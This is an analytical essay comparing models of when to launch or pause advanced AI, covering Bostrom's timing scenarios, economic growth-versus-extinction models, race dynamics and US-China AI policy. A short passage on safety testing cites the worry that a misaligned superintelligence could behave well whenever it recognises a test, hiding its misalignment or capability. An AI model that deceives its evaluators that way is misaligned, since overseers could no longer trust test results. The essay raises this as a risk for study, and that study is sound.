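
Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. So he thinks a pause at that point would do more good than one of the same length years earlier.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. Until the system exists, safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year. For the first few months afterwards it lowers the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year, then at 25 per cent for a year, and after that much more slowly. He calculates that the best pause is 1.3 years, and that if people could also build the system sooner, they should build it immediately and still pause for that long.

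This is the most accelerationist result in the paper. The extinction risk at launch is about 20 per cent with the normal five years of development and the pause, and about 26 per cent without those five years. The plan therefore saves five years but adds about six percentage points of extinction risk. By the reasoning of Bostrom's 2003 paper, avoiding those six points would be worth a delay of 60 million years.

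The plan also works only if people actually pause. If competition prevents this, they launch at a 50 per cent risk, compared with 39 per cent if they had taken the five years and not paused. Bostrom says the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead, which leaves little room for a pause of 1.3 years unless its rivals agree to one. He adds that a pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again, drive research into military programmes, or gradually become a permanent ban. He concludes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

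Another version of the model includes safety tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, so Bostrom treats seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 per cent as equally likely, which makes the average risk 50 per cent. By the first test, safety work has cut the average to 40 per cent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk, so a pass lowers the average to about 24 per cent and a fail raises it to about 64. People can then launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

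Using tests to decide when to launch depends on dangerous systems failing them. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that people would know if AI had reached the level of "a country of geniuses". Haggstrom answers that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems behaved perfectly whenever they recognised a test, passing would be weak evidence of safety, and developers who relied on it would launch too soon.

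### The old, the poor and the young

People of different ages should want different launch dates. A woman of 80 might have 8 years left and a boy of 10 might have 70. If we put those figures into the same formula and spread each person's chance of death evenly over time, she should want an immediate launch at a 50 per cent risk, while he should want to wait about 14 years, until the risk is 12 per cent.

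Bostrom argues that counting benefits for more when they go to people who are worse off favours faster AI development. The poor and sick have less to lose, and many of them can't wait for better odds. An opposing view is that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom thinks this seems plausible mainly because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up no more than a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

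He is probably right that a healthy woman of 80 would have as much reason to go on living as anyone. But he judges who is worse off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If the launch fails, the worst off are the children who die at ten. Someone who gives priority to the worst off should give that outcome great weight, which is a reason for caution.

### Consent to a shared risk

Haggstrom thinks developers need informed consent because, unlike a patient who can refuse heart surgery, people cannot opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

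A majority vote is not the same as consent. Three patients on a ward can't consent to an operation on the fourth. A vote is more like a democracy's decision to go to war, which exposes some people to a danger they voted against. It is still much better than letting a few executives decide. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as a man with pancreatic cancer who would gladly take the risk. But if killing is worse than failing to save, permission matters more when developers endanger him than when governments make him wait.

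How much consent matters also depends on the size of the risk. Airlines fly over millions of people without asking them, because the danger to each is tiny. A launch with a one in a billion chance of killing everyone might be similar, but the launches in Bostrom's table carry risks of 15 to 25 per cent.

In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the related objection that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a utilitarian planner choose the date. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. He added that the actual decision will probably come from a process that isn't fully legitimate, so people need to know which way to try to influence it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the calculation has to include what patients care about. Kulveit listed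 things it leaves out, such as wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands.

### What existing people want

Haggstrom thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but he hasn't surveyed people to find out. He also objects that Bostrom can disown the paper's conclusions by calling them the results of one assumption, while readers treat them as advice. Jack Clark already did so to some extent in his summary of the paper. When Kulveit predicted the same problem, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible and said he wasn't particularly good at staying on message.

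Barnett, the paper's most prominent supporter in the discussion, is more willing to draw the practical conclusion. He argues that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of living people, including the forum's readers and their parents. He rejects the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" because counting 10²³ possible people would make the interests of everyone alive almost irrelevant in any calculation. He also admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, so his estimate of that risk matters as much as his moral view.

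People who defend the person-affecting view often say it is close to how most of us behave. We have fewer children than our grandparents did, and we spend far more on ourselves than on the distant future. They also cite a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, who found that most people don't think extinction is uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. But participants were much more likely to call it uniquely bad when told that survivors would have a very good future.

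The view also has some strange implications. *Against person affecting views* (2009) describes a world in which everyone is sterile, so there will be no future generations, but life otherwise goes on. On a person-affecting view, the sadness of people who wanted children counts, but the loss of everything later people would have done and enjoyed doesn't. Thornley raises a different problem, using cases in which one person divides into two, such as when surgeons put each half of her brain into a different body. He argues that in these cases person-affecting views either face the same kinds of puzzles as impersonal views or turn out not to be very person-affecting.

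Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned like this. Suppose a gamble gives everyone 1,400 years if it succeeds, kills everyone if it goes badly, and otherwise changes nothing. For people with 40 years left, a 1 per cent chance of success would justify an extinction risk of up to 34 per cent. If each generation took the gamble at those odds until it succeeded or killed everyone, humanity would die out in 34 cases out of 35, even though every generation had acted in its own interest. Bostrom could reply that earlier generations had no plausible way to live for centuries, but their lack of options doesn't make the reasoning any safer.

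Most people care somewhat about those who come after them, even if they care more about their own families. One reader suggested changing the model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the worked example, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5. Their life expectancy would fall from about 900 years to 810, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 7 per cent.

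## Models that weigh growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's calculations count years of life, so they leave out higher income, which is most of what economists expect from AI. Economists weighing income against extinction usually imagine a planner who decides for everyone. The planner must choose how long to run a technology that makes people richer every year but might also kill everyone in any year it runs.

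### Jones's planner

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

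*g* > δ × *v*(*c*)

- *g* is the growth rate that AI brings.
- δ is the chance of extinction in a year.
- *c* is consumption per person, with today's American average as 1.
- *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* starts at about 6. At first, a year of AI brings a gain of 10 per cent and a loss of 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent. But *v* rises because each year of life becomes worth more as people get richer, and the planner should stop when it reaches 10, where the loss equals the gain.

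How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for well-being:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or *ū* + ln *c* if γ = 1

Here γ is the curvature, and *ū* is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, every doubling halves the remaining gap between well-being and its maximum.

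A reader can work out both results by hand.

- If γ is 1, *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. This reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, so people become e⁴, or about 55, times as rich. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67 per cent. The planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction.
- If γ is 2, *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, so people become only 57 per cent richer. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

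With γ at 1, the planner runs AI for forty years if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but never switches it on if the risk is 2 per cent, because even the first year would then bring a loss of 12 per cent and a gain of only 10.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In Jones's second model, all the extinction risk comes at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The figures below are the highest extinction risks at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare.

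| Curvature γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, a planner would refuse infinite wealth that came with an 8 per cent risk of extinction. The average American already has a well-being of 6 on a scale whose maximum is 7. Ordinary growth would raise that to an average of 6.5 over the future, with later years discounted. Infinite wealth would add only the remaining 0.5, which justifies a risk of at most 0.5/7, or 7.1 per cent.

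Longer lives make much more difference than extra consumption, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. In this model a lower death rate also means the planner discounts the future less, at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2. A well-being of 7 a year is then worth 7/0.015, or 467, compared with 6.5/0.02, or 325, without AI. The tolerable risk rises to 1 − 325/467, about 30 per cent. Bostrom's break-even risks are so high for much the same reason, since he assumes AI would add centuries to people's lives.

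So an accelerationist whose case rests on higher incomes has to argue for a low γ. The happiness surveys that Stevenson and Wolfers studied fit a logarithmic formula, which corresponds to a γ of 1. But those surveys record how satisfied people say they are, which may be a poor guide to the gambles they would take with their lives. If γ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that γ is so low.

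### Certain extinction in 196 years

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a result that looks far more reckless. They suppose that AI takes over the economy's main decisions and raises growth to 30 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent without it. If γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts future well-being at 3 per cent a year, the planner accepts certain extinction if it comes at least about 196 years after the takeover.

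Discounting explains most of this. At 3 per cent a year, everything after year 196 counts for e^(−0.03 × 196), or 0.28 per cent, of the value of the whole future. Growiec and Prettner find that if extinction would come immediately, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 per cent, but the table and the summary both give 0.28.) The planner values the extra growth at 0.28 per cent of the future, and will accept an expected loss of up to that much whether extinction would come immediately or later. So this planner is much more cautious than Jones's, who accepts a risk of 4.9 per cent even when γ is 2.

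The two planners differ so much because Growiec and Prettner assume a much higher value of life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their tables imply that it is now about 47,000 times that minimum. If γ is 1.5, people already have 99.5 per cent of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. That seems far too high, because a multiple of 47,000 would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year for an American who consumes $40,000 a year. If we keep their other assumptions but use Jones's value of life, the tolerable immediate risk rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent, and the acceptable date of extinction moves from 196 years to about 63.

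Growiec and Prettner agree with Jones that curvature is important. If γ is 1, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 per cent. Even so, this planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of annual consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Both papers mostly compare adopting AI with never adopting it, but the public argument is about pace. We can use Growiec and Prettner's assumptions to calculate how long the planner would wait for a system that was certain to be safe. If γ is 1 and the alternative is an immediate launch with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the planner would wait about eight years. That is a long wait for a planner who would accept nearly even odds of extinction if the alternative were never adopting AI, though the calculation assumes that waiting removes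 the risk completely.

### Hurrying through a dangerous period

In Jones's model, the planner can eliminate the risk by switching AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological progress is dangerous too, because nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses already exist. A catastrophe is bound to happen unless the yearly risk falls towards zero. If better technology would eventually make the world safe, developing it faster means living through fewer dangerous years.

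Suppose people have to pass through a stage of technology in which the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year. If the stage lasts 20 years, they have an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. If they develop technology twice as fast, the stage lasts 10 years and their chance of surviving rises to 90 per cent.

Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety, because a rich society gains little from more consumption and has a lot to lose. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk therefore rises at first and then falls, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The same curvature makes growth safer in their model and makes Jones's planner wary of AI.

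Their own example produces a modest benefit. The risk is 0.1 per cent a year and rising, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead skips about 1.1 per cent of total risk and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points.

*AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, applies this reasoning to AI. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, the post argues, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger. This follows only under certain assumptions:

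1. The danger depends on which technologies exist, rather than on the act of introducing new ones.
2. Protective technologies and institutions speed up as much as dangerous ones.
3. If the benefit is to come from greater spending on safety, governments respond to danger roughly as a wise planner would, and γ is above 1.

The first assumption fits nuclear arsenals better than it fits superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the first superintelligence will kill everyone, a danger people face once, however quickly they reach it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if each new technology carries a fixed, one-time risk, introducing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If people also have less time to prepare for each technology, the total risk rises.

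They also give a counterexample to their own result, in which safety measures improve only with the passage of time, regardless of progress in other technology. In that case, speeding up the dangerous technology enough can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Alignment research might be partly like this, because some experiments and arguments take time however fast the computers are. Better AI also helps safety researchers and vaccine designers, as an accelerationist could point out, but under the model it has to help them enough to keep up with the dangerous technology.

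The argument is stronger against very long pauses. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction a year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand-year pause in AI. A ten-year pause would add about one percentage point of risk from those dangers, so it would improve the overall chance of survival if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", which still implies that growth can be too fast.

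### Science that also makes weapons

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science might let terrorists design deadlier viruses sooner. Clancy considers only biological dangers and leaves out AI, partly because companies rather than universities now drive its progress.

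He finds that if extinction is impossible, faster science is worth it unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15 per cent of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population. He compares this limit with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people spent dozens of hours debating such risks. Half were specialists, and half were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. Both groups expected deaths to be well below his limit.

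The possibility of extinction makes it much less clear whether people should speed up science. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do, even after the two groups had debated each other. In one version of his model, if the specialists are right, people who value the future at more than 100 years of present welfare shouldn't speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, people would have to value the future enormously more than that before speeding up science became a mistake. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

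Someone with a person-affecting view might count only the 40 or so years that the average living person has left. They would then favour faster science under either forecast. Someone who takes an impersonal view and trusts the specialists' forecast would oppose faster science.

Clancy also describes a case in which the order of discoveries matters more than their speed. A donor makes biological research more productive, and terrorists learn to build a new virus before AI has provided a defence against it. If the donor had done nothing, the defence would have come first.

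### Moving the end as well as the middle

In "On the Value of Advancing Progress" (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simpler change, where everything humanity would have achieved happens a year sooner. He shows that the value of this change depends on whether humanity's end also comes sooner.

Suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, and life improves steadily from 1 unit of well-being a year now to 10 units a year at the end. If we advance progress by a year, we skip a year at today's level.

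- If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people get an extra year at the highest level. They gain 10 units and lose 1, for a net gain of 9.
- If humanity will end because of a technology that it invents in its thousandth year, that invention also comes a year sooner. People get no extra year at the end, so they simply lose the 1 unit they skipped.

Cowen's case for growth also depends on whether faster progress would bring forward the end of humanity, because a permanent gain in income lasts only as long as there are people to enjoy it. Ord doesn't claim to know the answer, but he argues that advocates of faster progress need to know it and usually don't ask. He suggests that changing which technologies come first may be better than speeding up all of them.

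His calculation adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live and doesn't discount the future. The result could be different on a person-affecting view. A 70-year-old man with heart disease might gain a decade of life if a treatment arrives a year sooner, but he loses nothing if extinction comes in 3025 instead of 3026.

### Buying safety with time

Jones notes that he leaves out safety research, which might make it best to delay AI until the risk has fallen. Gan (2026) builds a model around safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, below about 1 per cent a month. It also wants no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late, in case a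 rival catches up.

In Gan's main scenario, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all its programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. To keep the final system below the ceiling, researchers have to cut its danger by a factor of 57, or halve it about 5.8 times. If the whole company worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

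Gan proposes doing safety research first and starting the original development plan later. Available computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the plan with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. In one version of the proposal, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it in the first two.

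Gan doesn't convert risk into money, so readers have to judge whether a 67-point reduction in risk is worth 13 per cent of five years' services. Most people would surely think so. But Gan takes the 75 per cent figure and most of the other inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. The model also doesn't include a rival that responds to the company's actions.

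### What drives each answer

| Model | Main result | Assumption that drives it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, income only | A 33% extinction risk is acceptable | Each doubling of consumption is worth the same | With γ at 2, the limit is 4% |
| Jones, longer lives | A 29% risk is acceptable even if γ is 2 | AI halves the death rate | If AI cures nothing, the limit is 4.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Certain extinction is acceptable after 196 years | 3% discounting and a very high value of life | With Jones's value of life, it is acceptable after about 63 years |
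| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Faster growth lowers total risk | Danger depends on which technologies exist, and protection keeps up | If each new technology carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference |
| Clancy | Faster science is worth its dangers | Superforecasters are right about extinction | If specialists are right, it isn't worth it for a future valued at over 100 years of present welfare |
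| Ord | Advancing progress by a year gains nothing | The end of humanity also comes a year sooner | If the end has a fixed date, people gain a better year |
| Gan | Delay cuts the risk from 75% to 8% | Safety research is productive enough | If it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan keeps both promises |

### Whose estimate and whose welfare

None of these models can establish how large the risk from AI is. Growiec and Prettner list experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, which run from under 0.01 per cent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to over 95 per cent, for Yudkowsky. LeCun would go ahead and Yudkowsky would refuse whether the tolerable risk were 5 or 30 per cent, so a better formula for well-being won't settle their disagreement.

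The planner also has to decide whose value of life to use. Jones's figure of 6 is for the average American. If γ is 2, his formula implies that a woman who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption (7 × 0.5 − 1). At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, a year of AI would bring her a gain worth 10 per cent of her yearly consumption and an expected loss worth 5 per cent. She would want to run it, but the average American would refuse. An American who consumes twice the average would refuse even at a risk of 1 per cent. Most of the world's people consume less than half as much as the average American. Because extinction would kill everyone, the planner can't give each person the level of risk they prefer.

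Jones's planner also counts people who will exist only if others live longer. In one of his examples, AI doubles lifespans while the number of births each year stays the same. This doubles both the population and total welfare, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent. Someone who cares about how well people live, not how many there are, has less reason to take that risk.

Finally, Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Anyone who agrees with them should think his planner accepts too much risk.

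## Strategic arguments from rivals, markets and inevitability

A person can want faster AI without thinking AI is good. Some physicists who dreaded the atomic bomb helped build it because they feared Germany would build one first. People now argue similarly that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will build the most powerful AI, and that if careful companies slow down, careless ones will overtake them. Anthropic has long used a version of the second argument to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous.

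### Two teams in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race. It has four rules.

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so cutting safety helps a team to win.
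- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. If it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, nobody minds who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The table shows the teams' expected scores when each chooses between full safety and a safety of 0.8, with Team A's score first.

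| | B keeps full safety | B cuts safety to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps full safety** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| **A cuts safety to 0.8** | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by cutting safety, and the same is true of B. So both cut, and both end up with 0.40 when they could have had 0.50. They also have reason to keep cutting. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk for nothing. The gain equals the loss when

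*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

which is 0.5 here. At that point the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team expects a score of only 0.25.

But if µ is at least *e* × *n*, every team keeps full safety, because taking risks gains them too little. Halving the enmity in the example would meet this condition. The next table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, with µ still at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
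|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a weak team takes risks to catch up and a leader with a close rival takes risks to stay ahead.

The race argument is right that holding back alone is a disadvantage. When B cuts safety to 0.8 and A doesn't, A's score falls to 0.32. But the chance of disaster is then about 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if both cut, so A's restraint makes everyone safer while making B more likely to win. A does better by holding back if *e* is below about 0.44. An American who thinks a future led by working Chinese AI would be bad, but less than 44 per cent as bad as a disaster, should therefore prefer restraint in this example even if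 China doesn't hold back.

A careful company that joins the race to keep out a careless one could lower the overall risk or raise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the careful company's AI would carry a 5 per cent risk and its rival's 20 per cent. If the careful company joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 12.5 per cent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and their risks rise to 15 and 30 per cent, the average is 22.5 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk if the careful company had stayed out.

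Competitors in a race can also overestimate a rival's progress. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it for that reason.

### How the race became policy

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan called for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, and tighter controls on chip exports. It also called for research into making AI easier to understand and control, but set no limit on the pace of development.

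In September 2026, while the heads of leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

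The race model provides a good argument for leadership. When every team knows every other's capability, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If *e* is 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.8 raises that safety level from 0.3 to 0.8. A government that wants AI to be safe therefore has a reason to keep its companies ahead. But the lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, which a leader that refuses to slow down is not doing.

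That same month, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as promising to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

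The two governments have since agreed on a little more. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. Three days later in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

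This promise is evidence against the claim that rivals can't agree on anything while they compete. But it was easy to make, since it slows neither side down, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed an AI system's advice or just approved it. Sharing test methods could matter more, because it would help both countries build safer systems without revealing how capable those systems are. In the modelled race, revealing capabilities increases the danger.

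AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips. If he is right, the United States has more room for precautions than the race argument implies. But a lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models, and Bessent has an interest in saying that the export controls work.

### Whether many AI systems are safer than a few

Some accelerationists fear a government with sole control of powerful AI more than they fear AI itself. They want many competing systems and expect safety rules to leave only a few.

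In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Andreessen divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms he borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drink ruined lives, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling drink illegally. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are executives who want protection from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He expects the bootleggers to get what they want, as he thinks the biggest banks did when they grew bigger under the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

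Andreessen is right to worry that safety rules could favour large companies. A safety audit that costs $5 million takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million a year, but 0.01 per cent of one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers can allow for the difference, as California did in 2025 when it reserved the heaviest duties in its AI safety law for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but that didn't show that the Baptists who supported it were wrong about drink. As an investor in AI start-ups, Andreessen also gains if there are no rules, but that doesn't show that he is wrong either.

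A deeper argument for decentralisation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) argues that no planner can collect the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let them act on one another's knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. By the same reasoning, no official knows whether a farmer in Kenya or a notary in Lyon will find the best use for an AI model, so it seems wise to let everyone try.

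But a price reflects a cost only if someone has to pay it. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model a month early, and the hurry adds a one in a million chance of killing everyone. That is 8,000 deaths on average. At $10 million a life, roughly what American regulators use, the expected harm is $80 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its owners' expected loss is $1 million, plus the tiny risk to their own lives. They would make a large profit from a decision that does eight times as much harm as it earns. The threat of lawsuits wouldn't change this, because after such a disaster nobody would be left to sue. Hayek accepted the general point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that prices can't deal with harms such as factory smoke, which fall on people other than the owner, and that society needs another remedy for them.

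Whether many systems are safer than a few also depends on whether the others can contain a bad one. If a single bad system can kill everyone, each extra developer adds another chance of disaster. If twenty developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one, the combined chance is about 18 per cent. More teams usually mean more danger in the race model too, but one case favours decentralisation. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

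Having many AI systems doesn't guarantee that they will keep one another in check. VOA notes that nearly 700 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. All of them ran on OpenAI's models, so they were likely to share the same faults.

Sole state control of AI is also dangerous, since a government that could read every message and needed no soldiers would be very hard to remove. But a shared risk can be controlled in other ways. For example, hundreds of airlines compete for passengers, and all of them have to meet similar safety standards.

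### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin shares the fear of concentrated power, but doubts that competition will take care of everything else. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (November 2023), he agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. He added that people should choose its direction as well as its speed. He called his proposal d/acc, where the *d* stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

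His test is whether a technology makes it easier to defend people or to attack them. Where attacking is easy, people need a powerful ruler to protect them, and where defending is easy, they can be both safe and free. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to stay independent with a very decentralised government. The technologies he wants to speed up protect against four kinds of threat:

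- large physical attacks, through things like local power supplies that keep working when the grid fails;
- disease, through cleaner indoor air, vaccines that can be developed quickly, and nasal sprays that stop infections from spreading;
- cyberattacks, through software that is much harder to break into;
- deception, through tools such as the notes that users of X add to misleading posts.

*d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) ended a one-day summit whose themes also included longevity and decentralised AI. Longevity research may be well worth speeding up, but it doesn't defend anyone against an attacker, so d/acc now covers somewhat more than technologies that pass the test of helping defenders.

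The idea comes largely from Bostrom, who proposed differential technological development in 2002. He argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano added in 2014 that growth must eventually reach physical limits, so growing faster now makes little difference to the distant future, while the order in which technologies arrive could determine whether there is one.

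An invented example shows the difference from plain acceleration. Suppose that in 2026 terrorists are nine years from being able to engineer a deadly virus, and a vaccine against it is twelve years away. People will be defenceless for three years, from 2035 to 2038. If all research goes twice as fast, the virus is possible in mid-2030 and the vaccine arrives in 2032, so the dangerous period shrinks to a year and a half. If only vaccine research goes twice as fast, the vaccine arrives in 2032, three years before anyone can make the virus. Slowing all research to half speed would be the worst of these plans, because it would leave people defenceless for six years.

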